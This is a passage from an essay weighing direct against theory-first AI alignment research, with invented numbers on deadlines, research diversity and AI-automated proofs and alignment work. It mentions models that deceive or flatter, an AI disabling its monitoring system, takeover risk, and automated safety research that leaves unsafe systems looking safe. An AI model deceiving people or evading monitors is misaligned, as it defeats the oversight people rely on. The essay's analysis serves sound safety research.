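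Another reply is that direct work has no exact target either. As Bowkis and colleagues explain, nobody can put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm just to see what it does. Researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests and deliberately misaligned models, and then must judge what the results imply. This is correct, but theorists can work for years with a definition that turns out to be irrelevant, whereas someone who tests a monitoring tool on a real model will often learn within weeks that it misses something.

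### The deadline

A route that would succeed in twenty years is of little use if dangerous systems arrive in five. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this matters. Direct work succeeds at a constant rate of 2% a year. An indirect route takes b years to build, during which it cannot succeed, and then succeeds at a rate of 15% a year. The chances of success within t years are

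$$P_{\text{direct}}=1-e^{-0.02t},\qquad P_{\text{indirect}}=1-e^{-0.15(t-b)}\ \text{ for } t>b.$$

The two routes are equal when 0.02t = 0.15(t − b), which gives t ≈ 1.15b. The indirect route catches up after about 11.5 years if the building takes 10 years, and after about 2.9 years if it takes 2.5.

| Time available | Direct work | Indirect route, 10 years to build | Indirect route, 2.5 years to build |
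|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 0% | 31% |
| 10 years | 18% | 0% | 68% |
| 20 years | 33% | 78% | 93% |

The building time matters so much here because the finished theory is assumed to be powerful, but it might be useless. If the theory has only a 10% chance of being able to solve the problem at all, the indirect route's chance of success can never exceed 10%, a level that direct work reaches in a little over five years. To beat direct work over 10 years, even the route that takes 2.5 years to build needs at least a 27% chance that its theory is workable. The slower route needs a 42% chance to beat direct work over 20 years.

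Some alignment theorists expect to have very little time. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. On that schedule, even the faster route would barely have time to catch up.

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* adds that progress on alignment may bring the deadline closer, because others nearby can use some of the same insights to make AI systems more capable. A theory that explained how networks learn would carry this risk too. According to the essay, finishing alignment before the capabilities arrive no longer seems feasible without unusually impressive theoretical triumphs. That exception describes what the world would need, but gives supporters of indirect work no reason to expect it.

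Their better reply is that the calculation treats both kinds of success as equal. If direct methods work only until AI becomes superhuman, a success after three years may not last. The indirect route could then be worth pursuing even if it is more likely to fail.

### Spreading the bets

A field can pursue several approaches at once. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out that what is best for each scientist may be bad for science as a whole. If everyone joins the most promising approach, it soon has more people than it can use well, while nobody tries the alternatives.

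For example, suppose that 100 researchers working directly on a problem would have a 30% chance of solving it, and 90 would have a 29% chance. The other 10 could work on an indirect route with a 5% chance. If the two efforts succeed or fail independently, splitting the group raises the total chance to

$$1-0.71\times0.95\approx 33\%.$$

The split is worthwhile even though the indirect route is far less promising, but this assumes that the two routes succeed or fail independently. If the indirect route could succeed only where direct work also succeeds, the total chance of success would fall to 29%. If it could succeed only where direct work fails, the total would rise to 34%. For this reason, Ryan Kidd's *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023) recommended agendas with "decorrelated failure modes".

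By this standard, the alignment agendas are less diverse than their mathematics suggests. ARC's work and ambitious interpretability both depend on trained networks having explanations that are reasonably easy to find, so finding that they don't could ruin both. Debate depends more on whether judges can recognize a good argument. A funder who already supports ARC would therefore diversify more by adding debate than by adding ambitious interpretability.

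Kitcher also asked how self-interested scientists might end up spread across approaches. Michael Strevens later argued that the priority rule helps, because it gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. A scientist may then prefer an unlikely approach with few competitors to a more promising one with many. This incentive is weaker in alignment, where a few funders and companies pay for much of the work and can steer people towards whatever they find most promising.

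Michael Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes how he and Ryan Muldoon criticized both models and developed a different one. Kitcher and Strevens assumed that scientists know how likely each approach is to succeed and how many others are working on it. Weisberg and Muldoon represent approaches as points in a landscape, where height is how much a scientist would learn and scientists discover the terrain only by exploring it. This is closer to alignment, where nobody knows whether an indirect route has a 5% or a 0.05% chance of succeeding. Their criticism doesn't refute the case for some diversity, but it means that a funder can't use the models to decide how much diversity to fund.

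Research can be worthwhile even if it reduces risk only slightly. Christiano, who runs ARC, thinks its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. That would be an excellent result for a small organization, although he is judging his own organization's work and nobody can check his estimate.

### What AI mathematicians change

AI systems could greatly shorten the time it takes to build a theory. *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (Kearns and Roth, 2026) reported in May that AI tools could already turn a high-level sketch into a rigorous proof. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes an independent test of four AI systems, using models available in late May, on ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor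 revisions, typically for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. By the end of November, AI had also proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP.

All these problems had exact statements, and people or programs could check the answers. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks *crisp*. They call a task *fuzzy* if it lacks clear criteria for success, so that reasonable experts may disagree about the result. An indirect route includes both crisp tasks, such as proving an intermediate statement, and fuzzy ones, such as choosing the right definition of an explanation or a catastrophe.

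To see how this limits the gain, suppose that 8 of the 10 years of building consist of proving things and 2 consist of finding the right concepts. If AI makes proving 16 times faster and does not help with concepts, the total falls to

$$\frac{8}{16}+2=2.5\text{ years},$$

the shorter building time in the table. Even instant proofs could not bring it below 2 years. If the work divides equally, the total is about 5.3 years, and the indirect route draws level with direct work only after about 6.1.

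It is hard to say which division is more realistic. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes an older prediction that automated provers would fail on most theorems whose proofs depend on developed theories. The Riemann proof refutes the strong version of that prediction, but it relies on theory that mathematicians had already built. Tao stresses that AI tools owe their success to theories that people have rebuilt and simplified over centuries, and that many applications are feasible only after this work. ARC has no comparable body of theory about explanations of neural networks. AI would have to help create one, and the 2026 proofs are much weaker evidence that it can do this than that it can use existing theory.

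### Automating alignment research

AI also speeds up direct work. If it raised the success rate of direct work from 2% to 8% a year, the indirect route that takes 2.5 years to build would need about 5.4 years to catch up instead of 2.9.

The best evidence so far that alignment research can be automated comes from direct work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the model's scores on several benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

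For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. But the comparison was uneven, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper on the same experiments, warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

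Theory is harder to score. *Automated alignment research abductively* reports that an AI research assistant was given two papers and told of an interest in how chatbots might serve advertisers better than they serve users. About 30 minutes later it returned four complete theory papers, which the report describes as well reasoned though imperfect. This is impressive, but the number of papers doesn't measure progress towards alignment, because someone still has to decide whether the models in them describe anything that matters.

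Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks automating alignment research is an especially important use of AI labour. Bowkis and colleagues accept that it may help but think it could also make developers confident in an unsafe system, even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards research that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people miss. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. If three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a system safe, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000 when their errors are independent, but 1 in 10 when the same flaw causes all of them.

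An exact theory would help with some of this, because a proof checker would reject a false proof however convincing it looked, though it couldn't detect that a theorem was about the wrong thing. Theorists therefore have a reason to automate proofs early while continuing to choose the definitions themselves.

Several organizations are now paying for such work. ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its research as possible. Irving left UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, to co-found Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a new research organization working on aligning superintelligence. In September the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will bypass academic peer review to publish ideas as quickly as possible.

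UK AISI's Alignment Project supports a wider range of research and has £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million and cover fields such as information theory and cryptography. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The first round drew more than 800 applications, and the project announced 60 grantees, or about one for every thirteen applications, so a shortage of people willing to try does not seem to be the main constraint.

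### Proofs that nobody understands

If AI does most of the proving, alignment researchers may end up with theorems that a computer has checked and nobody can explain. The Riemann hypothesis was briefly in that position. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, soon after the announcement, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. Proofs have a special status because a mathematician can, in principle, go through one and see why its conclusion holds without trusting anyone else. A formal proof that only a machine can follow establishes the result but does not give people this kind of reason to believe it. The Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines on AI in mathematics from June 2026, similarly names certainty and understanding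 as purposes of proof.

Calegari draws a different conclusion from the same concern for understanding. Writing as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, he disagreed with the mathematician Brian Conrad, who had called it outrageous that Alpöge released a proof he did not fully understand. A proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but now one can exist without that understanding. Calegari compares Alpöge to someone who found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf so that everyone can try to read it, and he concludes, "Now the work on RH can begin."

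Events have so far favoured Calegari's view. Within about ten days, others had turned the Lean code into a readable written proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports that Alpöge admitted to making the code longer as a joke. Readers may also learn what to expect from AI proofs, since *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that they tend to rebuild results from foundations where humans would cite a known shortcut.

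Readers get no reward from proof checkers for the effort this kind of reading takes. In October, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced initiatives to help mathematicians deal with AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) puts the combined commitment from OpenAI, Anthropic and the foundation at $15 million. The literature this money is for included 719 manuscripts in OpenAI's collection alone. Alignment has fewer experts to do the reading and less time to wait for them.

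For some purposes, developers could do without understanding why a result holds. A theorem that a particular model will not disable its monitoring system under stated conditions would be just as true if nobody could follow the proof. ARC's plan also relies on estimates from explanations that people don't need to read.

But people would have to understand the theorem, because a proof checker cannot verify that the formal description of the model, its surroundings and the harm to avoid is right. In ARC's example of the guarded diamond, an AI system could supply a valid proof that the camera will always show a diamond. Somebody would have to notice that the theorem is about the camera's picture rather than the diamond, though they could do so without reading the proof.
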